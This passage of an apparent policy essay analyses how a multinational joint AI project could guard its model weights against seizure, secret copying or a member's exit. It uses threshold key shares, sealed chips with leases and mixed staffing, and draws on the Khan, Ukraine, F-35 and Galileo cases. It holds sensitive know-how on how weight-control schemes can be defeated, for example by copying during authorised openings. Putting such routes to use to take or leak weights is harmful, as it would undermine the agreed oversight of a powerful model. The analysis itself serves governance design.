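The trial showed that people from seven countries could learn one another's procedures and run a complicated ship together. It didn't test whether a mixed crew could prevent a seizure, because the United States owned and commanded the ship and no government tried to take it. Unlike a ship, a data centre also can't leave its host's territory.

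The multilateral force failed for political reasons. According to the US State Department's *Introduction* to its records of the period, France opposed it from the start. Britain had strong reservations about its military aspects, and the Labour government elected in 1964 preferred not to take part. President Johnson stopped pushing for it when the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964) ordered American officials not to press for a binding agreement. The memorandum also required American consent to fire the weapons, but allowed this to be reconsidered if Europe one day united politically.

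Even if the crews had worked well together, the Europeans would therefore still have been unable to fire without Washington. Most American weapons would also have remained outside the force. At a US-British meeting recorded by the National Security Archive (1964), the British defence minister, Denis Healey, said that a mixed-manned force of land-based missiles would at best be a fraction of total American capacity. Governments may similarly find it easier to share a few AI sites if their own companies have many more chips outside the project.

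NATO approved neither the force nor a British alternative in 1965. In December 1966 it instead set up the Nuclear Planning Group, in which allies could discuss nuclear questions without crewing the missiles.

### What Khan learned at a contractor

Another risk for a joint project is that staff will pass on what they learn. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 at FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that did contract work on Urenco's centrifuges. *Part 1* (2021) summarises a British government file on the case. Khan spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge and several more days in the "brain box", a sensitive part of the Almelo site, where someone saw him with a writing pad. He and his wife also translated documents at home.

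The file gives conflicting accounts of Khan's security clearance. But Urenco's treaty required all three governments to agree before someone from a fourth country could see such information, and a Dutch security officer never told the governments' joint body about him. The officer later had to retire.

A Dutch government inquiry found in 1979 that Khan could have gathered all of FDO's centrifuge knowledge (*Kernenergie in Nederland*, 2005). *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007) links the work of Khan and his friend Henk Slebos to the 4-M, one of the most advanced centrifuge designs of the time, and traces Pakistan's second type of centrifuge to the German design that Khan translated. In 2004, Dutch ministers told parliament there were signs the technology had also reached Iran, North Korea and Libya (*Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*, Los Angeles Times).

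Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO whom Khan had asked to photograph centrifuge drawings, made two anonymous calls to FDO's parent company in 1975 about a foreign colleague, according to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021). FDO moved Khan to other work that year, after incidents that included suspicious behaviour at a nuclear trade fair, and he soon left for Pakistan. In September 1976, Veerman gave the details to the parent company's managers, with an officer of the Dutch security service present. FDO dismissed him in 1978. The Dutch authority for whistleblowers later found it likely that his dismissal was connected to his warnings, although the national ombudsman had concluded in 1986 that it was not directly linked to what he told the security service.

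In January 1980, the MP Tam Dalyell asked why the Dutch government had waited four years to tell Britain about the breach (Hansard (1980)). The energy minister Norman Lamont had told Parliament in 1979 that the three governments agreed the security rules, but each applied them on its own territory (Hansard (1979)). A mistake in the Netherlands could therefore expose German designs without Britain or Germany noticing. Staff at a joint AI site should probably be able to report suspicions directly to their own governments, since the host or its contractor may have reasons to keep a breach quiet.

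A rule admitting only members' nationals would have kept out Khan, a contractor's employee from outside the partnership, but not Klaus Fuchs. According to the foreword to Slijper's report, Fuchs fled Nazi Germany for Britain, joined the American bomb project with many other scientists from abroad, and passed weapon designs to the Soviet Union. Each added nationality gives foreign intelligence services more people to recruit or threaten, often through relatives in a country where the project can't protect them. Harack and colleagues describe a related conflict between the openness a state needs to prove it is keeping an agreement and the secrecy it wants for its own security.

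### Knowledge the members take home

Shared knowledge also protects the members, because it lets them rebuild after a seizure. The Khan case suggests they would need much more than documents. From Pakistan, Khan kept asking Urenco's staff and contractors for more information. Slebos flew there in late 1976, helped with technical problems and became a major supplier. Engineers who had run a joint site for years would go home with practical experience as well as the methods.

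If A seized its site, the other four members could train a new model in 125 days, provided they knew how. Under the rota with ten specialities, they would cover all ten between them. They should also rotate their staff. If the 40 foreigners at A's site serve for one year each, then in the fourth year 120 of the 160 who have worked there will be elsewhere, and A could detain only the 40 still at the site.

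But A's engineers would also learn from their colleagues, and after a few years they might understand the four specialities they are not supposed to work in. The project could separate the teams and restrict what each may read, but this would slow the research and make it harder for anyone to notice what the others are doing. Observers don't create this problem, since they can learn the methods without making the site depend on them.

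### Immunity and control from a distance

The treaty could give staff some legal protection. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 forbids a host country to enter an embassy without permission or to arrest its diplomats. A separate convention protects United Nations premises from search and confiscation. Similar rules for a joint project would make it a clear breach of the treaty for local police to arrest an engineer or search their phone on a pretext.

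Immunity would not stop a government that had decided to violate it. Iran held American embassy staff for 444 days from November 1979 despite the Vienna Convention. Even a law-abiding host may expel a diplomat without giving a reason, so a joint project would need its own rule against expulsions that leave a post empty. A's own nationals on the staff would probably have little protection from A's orders. Immunity from arrest also wouldn't help against an order like the American one of June 2026, which barred foreign staff from the models without detaining anyone.

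Remote operation reduces the number of people A can arrest. Operators in other countries could start jobs, change software and watch for faults, while a small local crew replaced chips and cables. After a seizure, A would have the machines but few people who knew how to run them. But the other members would have fewer witnesses inside, and A could cut the connection, reset ordinary servers and install its own software.

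Remote operation also gives power to whoever controls the console. If the only console were in B, B could halt all five sites and might be able to copy the weights without entering any of them. Two-person control would have to apply at the console as well, with operators in different countries approving each important command. Each site could require signatures from any three members before accepting a command, but its equipment would have to enforce this rule even after A had taken over the building.

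### When AI can do the departing experts' work

AI systems now do much engineering work, so a host may need foreign specialists less than a treaty's drafters expect. An AI system could help A's remaining staff find a software fault, understand unfamiliar code or write a new control program. Some routine recovery already needs little expert help. For example, a training run that uses Google's Decoupled DiLoCo continues when a group of chips fails. Someone still has to replace the broken parts, but the run needs fewer specialists on site.

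The project's own model may be better at AI engineering than anyone at the site. If A has a readable copy, it can use the model to do the work of foreign staff who leave, but A would lose a model that runs under a lease soon after losing the staff. Experts keep more of their leverage if their governments also control the key, because AI help can't supply a missing key.

A's other source of help is any models its own companies make. If the United States seized its site, it could replace the foreign experts with American models and deny those models to its former partners. A smaller host that seized its site while depending on American models could lose its foreign staff and its AI help at about the same time. AI therefore probably weakens the experts' leverage most against the member that already has the most chips.

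Before relying on mixed staffing, the members could measure how long a site keeps running without its foreign staff. For a week, they could send home everyone at a test site except the host's nationals, let those who stay use any AI system they like, and introduce a few serious faults. They would have to repeat the test often, because a site that stopped within a day this year might keep running next year with better AI.

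## What happens when the members fall out

States that sign a treaty as allies may be rivals ten years later, so a joint project needs terms for a member that leaves and for one the others want to remove. Forethought's draft treaty has neither. Members with two-thirds of the votes can keep an applicant out or decide how to enforce the agreement, but the draft has no rule for a departing founder's data centre, its part of the encrypted weights or the money it invested. The treaty would also be provisional. The members would have to agree on final terms within five years of creating AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, so they might be renegotiating just when the model is most valuable.

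If the treaty has no exit terms, or a member ignores them, the outcome depends on what each member physically holds.

### Four ruptures

In the five-member project, each member has one site and a fifth of the chips. The table shows who can run the model if E leaves, if the others expel E, if A, B and C break with D and E, or if all five stop cooperating. In the two designs with key shares, every site has an encrypted copy of the weights, each member keeps its key share at home, and the model is locked when the break comes. The sealed chips run on a lease that any three members can renew.

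| Design | E leaves, or the others expel it | A, B and C break with D and E | All five stop cooperating | Who can stop the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies | Every member | Every member | Every member | Nobody |
| Divided layers, no spares | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Any one member |
| Key shares, 3 of 5 | Any three of A, B, C and D | A, B and C together | Nobody | Any three members, until someone opens the model |
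| Key shares, 5 of 5 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Any one member, until someone opens the model |
| Sealed chips with a lease | Any three of A, B, C and D | A, B and C together | Nobody, once the lease ends | Any three members |

Members who can run the model can also train it further if their checkpoint includes the optimizer's data. A training run that takes 100 days on all five sites would take 125 days on four, 167 on three, 250 on two and 500 on one. If every member had a full copy, D and E would leave a three-two split with the same model as A, B and C, but would take 50% longer than them to train its successor. If all five fell out, the project would become five rival projects with identical models.

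If the members divide the layers among themselves, a falling-out leaves them without a working model only until they replace the missing layers. If the compute needed is proportional to the missing share of the weights, as in the earlier estimate, four members could replace E's block in 25 days. After a three-two split, A, B and C would need 67 days to replace the missing layers, and D and E would need 150. With a 5-of-5 key, neither side would have readable layers to build on, so both would have to start again, which would take A, B and C 167 days and D and E 250.

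The rows for key shares change if the members have already decrypted the model on ordinary chips, because the host of the site where they did so then has an unencrypted copy. If they decrypted it on sealed chips, a member on the losing side can use the model only until its lease ends.

Leaving and expulsion share a column because they leave the same things in the same places, but they differ in who picks the date. A member that plans to leave can prepare for months, while members that plan an expulsion can renew their shares and withhold the next lease before they announce it. The remaining members can't do this with divided layers or a 5-of-5 key, because expelling E would lock them out too.

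### Vetoes and coalitions

If any t of n members can run the model, any n − t + 1 can block it. With five members and a threshold of three, it takes three to run the model and three to block it. If the members split three to two, this is the only threshold that lets just one side run the model. With a threshold of two, both sides could run it, and with four, neither could.

Each departure makes the model easier to block. If E leaves and the threshold stays at three, any two of the remaining four members can block it. If D also leaves, each of the remaining three has a veto. To avoid this, the members would have to agree on a lower threshold and issue new shares while they still trusted one another.

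Requiring unanimity invites hold-up, in which one member demands payment for consent the others can't do without. Suppose the model is worth $10 billion a year to each member and all five must sign every lease. E refuses to sign until the others pay it $4 billion. Each of the four would rather pay $1 billion than lose $10 billion, so E probably gets the money, and B can make the same demand next year. The threat is most believable from a member that can manage without the model, such as one whose own companies sell something nearly as good. In Forethought's project, that member would be the United States.

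A veto can weaken a joint project even if nobody ever uses it, because the other members would probably anticipate its use. They might keep rival projects going at home as insurance and send their second-best engineers to the joint one.

If the threshold is lower, so that any three of the five members can open the weights, three members may be tempted to exclude the other two. Suppose the project earns 100 a year and each member takes 20. If A, B and C cut out D and E and still earn 100, they get about 33 each. D and E could respond by offering C 40 and keeping 30 each, and A could then outbid them. Whatever the division, some group of three could do better by agreeing to a different one. Bargaining over money alone could go on for years, but the first three members to open the weights on ordinary chips could each make a copy and would then no longer need partners.

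A, B and C would gain no income by forming a coalition without D and E if earnings are proportional to chips. D and E would take 40% of the chips with them, so the other three would share 60 and get 20 each, the same as before. But if E had only 5% of the chips and still took a fifth of the earnings, the other four could drop it and raise their income from 20 to nearly 24 each. A small member therefore has a lot of power when decisions must be unanimous, but the others can easily drop it when the voting threshold is low. This calculation leaves out military advantage, which may be worth more to three members if the other two don't have it.

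A project could use one threshold for opening the model and another for keeping it running. Bostrom suggests that several foreign governments could each hold a key and regularly send signed messages to American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. In his example, no government could halt the data centres alone, but any two-thirds could. With nine governments, six could halt them, and messages from four would keep them running. A few obstructive governments could not stop the project, but the host could also keep going after quarrelling with five of its nine partners.

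### Copying before the break

A member that fears being left without the model has a reason to copy it in advance. Let p be the chance of a rupture that leaves it with nothing, L its loss in that case, q the chance that the others catch it copying, and C the cost of being caught. Copying pays if

p × L > q × C

If L is 100, C is 40 and the member has a 10% chance of being caught, copying is worthwhile once p is above 4%. A member that suspects the others of copying will raise its estimate of p, so suspicion can spread until every member has a secret copy and little reason to stay.

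If the members share only a key, a member has the best chance to copy the weights during an authorised opening at its own site, so each might insist on hosting the openings.

Long notice periods, which are common in treaties, could make this worse, because a member that knows it will be out in a year has little to lose if the others catch it cheating. The project should probably end a departing member's access to the model at once and apply the long notice period only to its money, staff and contracts.

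### How fast a seized model ages

The others can make a seized model less valuable by training a better one. If A takes a copy of the weights and keeps a fifth of the chips, B, C, D and E together have four times as much compute as A. By the estimate cited earlier, better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. Two halvings would offset the fourfold advantage, so A could train a model as good as the others' next one about 16 months after they could. This assumes that both sides keep up with new methods and neither buys more chips. If the United States took its half of the compute under Forethought's plan, it would not lag behind the other eight founders.

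The first successor could be ready 125 days after the seizure, provided the four start immediately and agree on where to train it. They may not manage this in a crisis.

A seized model can still do everything it could do on the day it was taken, and loses value only relative to newer models. If it is good at breaking into computers, the danger will shrink as their owners fix the flaws it can find. If it can explain how to make a biological weapon, it will be as dangerous in five years as it is today. If it can do AI research, the member that took it could use it to catch up.

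### Terms for leaving

The members could give a neutral party a share of the key. Suppose the five members and the neutral party hold one share each, and opening the model takes four of the six shares. Four members can then open it by themselves, and two can't open it even with the neutral party's help. If the members split three to two, the neutral party decides whether the three can open the model, but it can't open the model alone.

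The government of whichever country hosted the neutral party's office could put pressure on it, and every member would try to influence its staff. If it refused to take sides in a political dispute, a three-two split among the members would leave the model locked. The treaty could reduce the pressure by giving it a mechanical rule, such as releasing its share to any three members who have asked for it publicly for 30 days. The neutral party could also store encrypted spares of divided layers, so that E couldn't leave with the only copy of its block. The members would have to test these spares from time to time, because E might have deposited a useless file.

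A treaty could require a leaver to delete its copy, but nobody could confirm that it had. Answering questions about a file's contents can prove that a state has the file, but not that it has deleted every copy. Inspectors can check a single device by filling its memory with random data, which leaves no room for the old contents, and then asking for all of the data back. They can't do this to every drive in a country, and the five-member project's model fits on one portable drive. A deletion clause is still worth having because it would put the leaver in clear breach if a copy surfaced later. The remaining members could hold back part of the leaver's refund for several years and keep the money if a copy surfaced in that time.

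Another approach is to let a departing member take an older checkpoint. In the copying example, a right to a checkpoint worth 70 would reduce the loss from a rupture to 30, and copying would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a rupture were above 13%. How much the project gives away depends on the checkpoint's age. Suppose a model took 100 days to train on all the chips, and E has a fifth of them. With two years of better methods, E could rebuild the model in about 63 days, so a two-year-old checkpoint would save E only about two months. A one-year-old checkpoint would save nearly six months, and a current one would save 500 days.

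However, E could pass the checkpoint to anyone, and if all five members left, each would own a full copy of the same old model. A comfortable exit also makes hold-up easier, because E can credibly threaten to leave. If the model could help someone make weapons, the members may not want to offer a departing member even an old checkpoint.

The members can also reissue the key shares without E, but they have to decide who may order a reissue. Any three members who can open the weights can also encrypt them again under a new key that excludes one or two members. A treaty could require four members to approve a reissue, but nothing technical would stop three members from ignoring the rule. Sealed chips could enforce the rule if their approved program never released the weights and accepted a new list of key-holders only with four members' signatures.

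### Ukraine's missiles

For more than four years, Ukraine guarded nuclear weapons that it could not freely use. Pifer (2011), in *The Trilateral Process*, counts 176 intercontinental missiles, 44 bombers and about 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. There were also some 2,500 tactical warheads, and within five months Russia removed all of them except those of the disputed Black Sea Fleet.

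After the Soviet Union broke up, the Russian president formally needed the agreement of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to use nuclear weapons. In *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, Budjeryn (2022) explains that in practice the president and the commander of the joint forces held launch authority, and that the chains of command and underground cables led to Moscow. The new states could not simply divide this system along their borders.

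Ukraine's control grew over time. In 1992 it took the missile troops into its own army, and both governments eventually said that a launch needed orders from both sides. Russian officials accused Ukraine of seeking the power to launch alone. American officials thought Ukraine might have the technical ability to do so, but that the Russians were exaggerating. In autumn 1993 the Americans learned that only Ukrainian soldiers were guarding the stored warheads. Russian commanders mostly trusted these soldiers, whom they had served with, but according to Pifer the commanders had also removed the firing devices from the stored warheads.

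Soon after independence, officers of the missile force told Ukrainian officials that the warheads would last 10 to 15 years at most, that Ukraine had no test site, and that the infrastructure would cost billions of dollars, possibly tens of billions. According to Russia in Global Affairs, Ukraine's takeover of the units threw warhead maintenance into confusion because a single centre in Moscow had previously controlled it. The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* cites newly found archive documents to dispute the common view that Ukraine was technically incapable of operating the weapons. Pifer also credits Ukraine with the skill to maintain a missile force, so the disagreement may be mainly about how much time and money full control would have required.

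Even without full control of the missiles, Ukraine could have obstructed the START arms-reduction treaty, which the United States and Russia wanted to bring into force, by keeping inspectors away. In May 1992, the two countries therefore accepted Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as parties to the treaty in exchange for a promise to give up nuclear weapons. A member of a joint AI project that holds an encrypted block of the model's layers might have similar bargaining power.

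The US Department of State's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994) records the settlement that the three presidents signed in January 1994. Ukraine would send its warheads to Russia and receive reactor fuel in return for the uranium in them. They made the exchange in stages. Within ten months, Russia was to supply fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine was to hand over at least 200 warheads. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to start the fuel deliveries and promised Ukraine at least $175 million towards dismantling. The last warhead left Ukraine in June 1996. Ukraine also received assurances about its security and borders. The National Security Archive notes that Russia later violated them.

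Ukraine and Russia could exchange warheads for fuel step by step because each could count what it received. Ukraine had halted shipments of tactical weapons in March 1992 because it had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling them, and resumed after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians watch. Watching a member delete a file doesn't give the same assurance, because the member could have kept another copy. An encrypted file also needs no maintenance, so a member could store it for decades while waiting for a way to decrypt it.

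### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey was a partner in the American-led F-35 fighter programme until it bought a Russian air-defence system that Washington considered a danger to the aircraft. In June 2019, Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said none of the steps against Turkey were irreversible and it could stay if it dropped the purchase (US Department of Defense (2019)). The Russian equipment arrived in July, and the United States removed Turkey from the programme. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the decision unilateral and unjustified (*Press Release Regarding the U.S.'s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019)).

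AIN's *Turkey Removed from F-35 Program* (2019) reports that the F-35s already handed over to Turkey had stayed in the United States for training, so Turkey owned jets it did not possess. The Americans suspended the training of Turkish pilots and mechanics, told them to go home by the end of the month, and shut Turkish staff out of the programme office. Owning a model would be of similarly little use to a member state if all the copies were in another member's data centres.

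The Americans needed Turkey's factories, which made 1,005 parts for the F-35, some of which had no other supplier. Three months before Turkey's expulsion, the programme office predicted that losing the factories would delay 50 to 75 aircraft over two years (Katz and Bertuca 2019, *F-35 PEO*). By December 2019, it had found new suppliers for every part, though about 15 were not yet being made at the current production rate (DefenseMirror, *Turkey's F-35 Program Ouster*). Although the United States expelled Turkey within days, an American official said that Turkish firms would continue to supply parts until about 2022 to avoid disrupting deliveries (Daily Sabah).

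Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD* reports Lord's estimate that moving the work would cost the United States $500–600 million, while Turkey would lose $9 billion in orders over the life of the programme. TurDef's *GAO*, which covers a later report by the US Congress's auditors, puts the cost of removing Turkey at $108 million. The two cost figures may not cover the same expenses, but both are much smaller than Turkey's estimated loss. Turkey's new fighter, the KAAN, first flew in February 2024.

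The programme resembles a model whose layers are divided among members, since the larger group could replace the parts Turkey had supplied, but Turkey could not build the whole aircraft alone. However, the Americans also had the assembled aircraft, while no member holding only some of the layers would have the complete model.

### Galileo, Eurodif and CERN

Britain helped pay for Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, and a British company built the navigation equipment for many of its satellites. After voting to leave the Union, Britain could keep using the open signal, like anyone else. It lost its role in the secure side of the system, including the encrypted signal for governments, because the Union decides who gets the keys. In 2018, the British government warned that excluding its companies could delay Galileo by up to three years and cost the Union up to €1 billion.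 The Union still moved a backup security centre from England to Spain and gave sensitive contracts to firms elsewhere. Britain spent tens of millions of pounds studying a system of its own, which might have cost £3–5 billion, but dropped the plan in September 2020 and continued to rely on the American GPS. Galileo's encrypted signal is the closest of these cases to a model locked with an expiring key, because a former member can own suitable receivers and still be unable to use the signal.

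Iran had even less under its control. In the mid-1970s, it lent France $1 billion for Eurodif's uranium-enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France, and acquired an indirect stake of about 10% with a right to the same share of the output. After the 1979 revolution, Iran stopped its payments and asked for the loan back, and France did not deliver the uranium. The dispute lasted until a 1991 settlement, which brought France's repayments to about $1.6 billion with interest. Iran remained a shareholder in name, but the plant ran without its participation until 2012.

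Iran had bought a share of Eurodif's enriched uranium but had neither the plant nor the technology to make it. It first enriched uranium at home on a significant scale in 2006, using centrifuges based on designs Khan took from Urenco. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason not to depend on foreign suppliers. If a member of a joint AI project can use the model only through a partner's servers, it might reach the same conclusion before the members fall out.

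A joint project can lose both people and equipment when it breaks with a partner, as CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, did with Russia. Russia was not a member state but had cooperated with CERN for decades. After the invasion of Ukraine, CERN's governing council announced in 2022 that it intended to let the agreement lapse, confirmed this in 2023, and ended the cooperation on 30 November 2024. This affected about 500 people at Russian institutes, though some had found posts at institutes elsewhere and could continue. CERN kept the accelerator but had to replace equipment that Russia had promised for its upgrade, at a cost of roughly 40 million Swiss francs. Russian physicists lost access to a machine that they had helped build and that Russia could not replace.

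The agreement with CERN had a fixed end date, so CERN's council only had to decline to renew it, and the experiments had more than two years to reassign the work. Giving that much notice might be too risky for a joint AI project. An engineer with two years' warning could take methods or help copy the weights, whereas a departing physicist had little to steal because CERN publishes its results.

### What a cable changes

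Warheads, fighters and satellites can't be sent over a network. Each warhead that Ukraine gave up moved from its stockpile to Russia's. Britain could not take a duplicate of Galileo when it left the European Union, and Turkey could not copy an F-35 parked in Arizona. In each dispute, the side that kept the working system could be confident that the other side didn't have one, and could negotiate about money and access without much hurry.

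If the members of a joint AI project fall out, two sides could each have the complete model, or one side could have it without the other knowing. A. Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs from Urenco was similar, because Urenco still had the designs after he copied them. But Pakistan still had to build the centrifuges, whereas a member that left with readable weights would need only sixteen chips to run the model.
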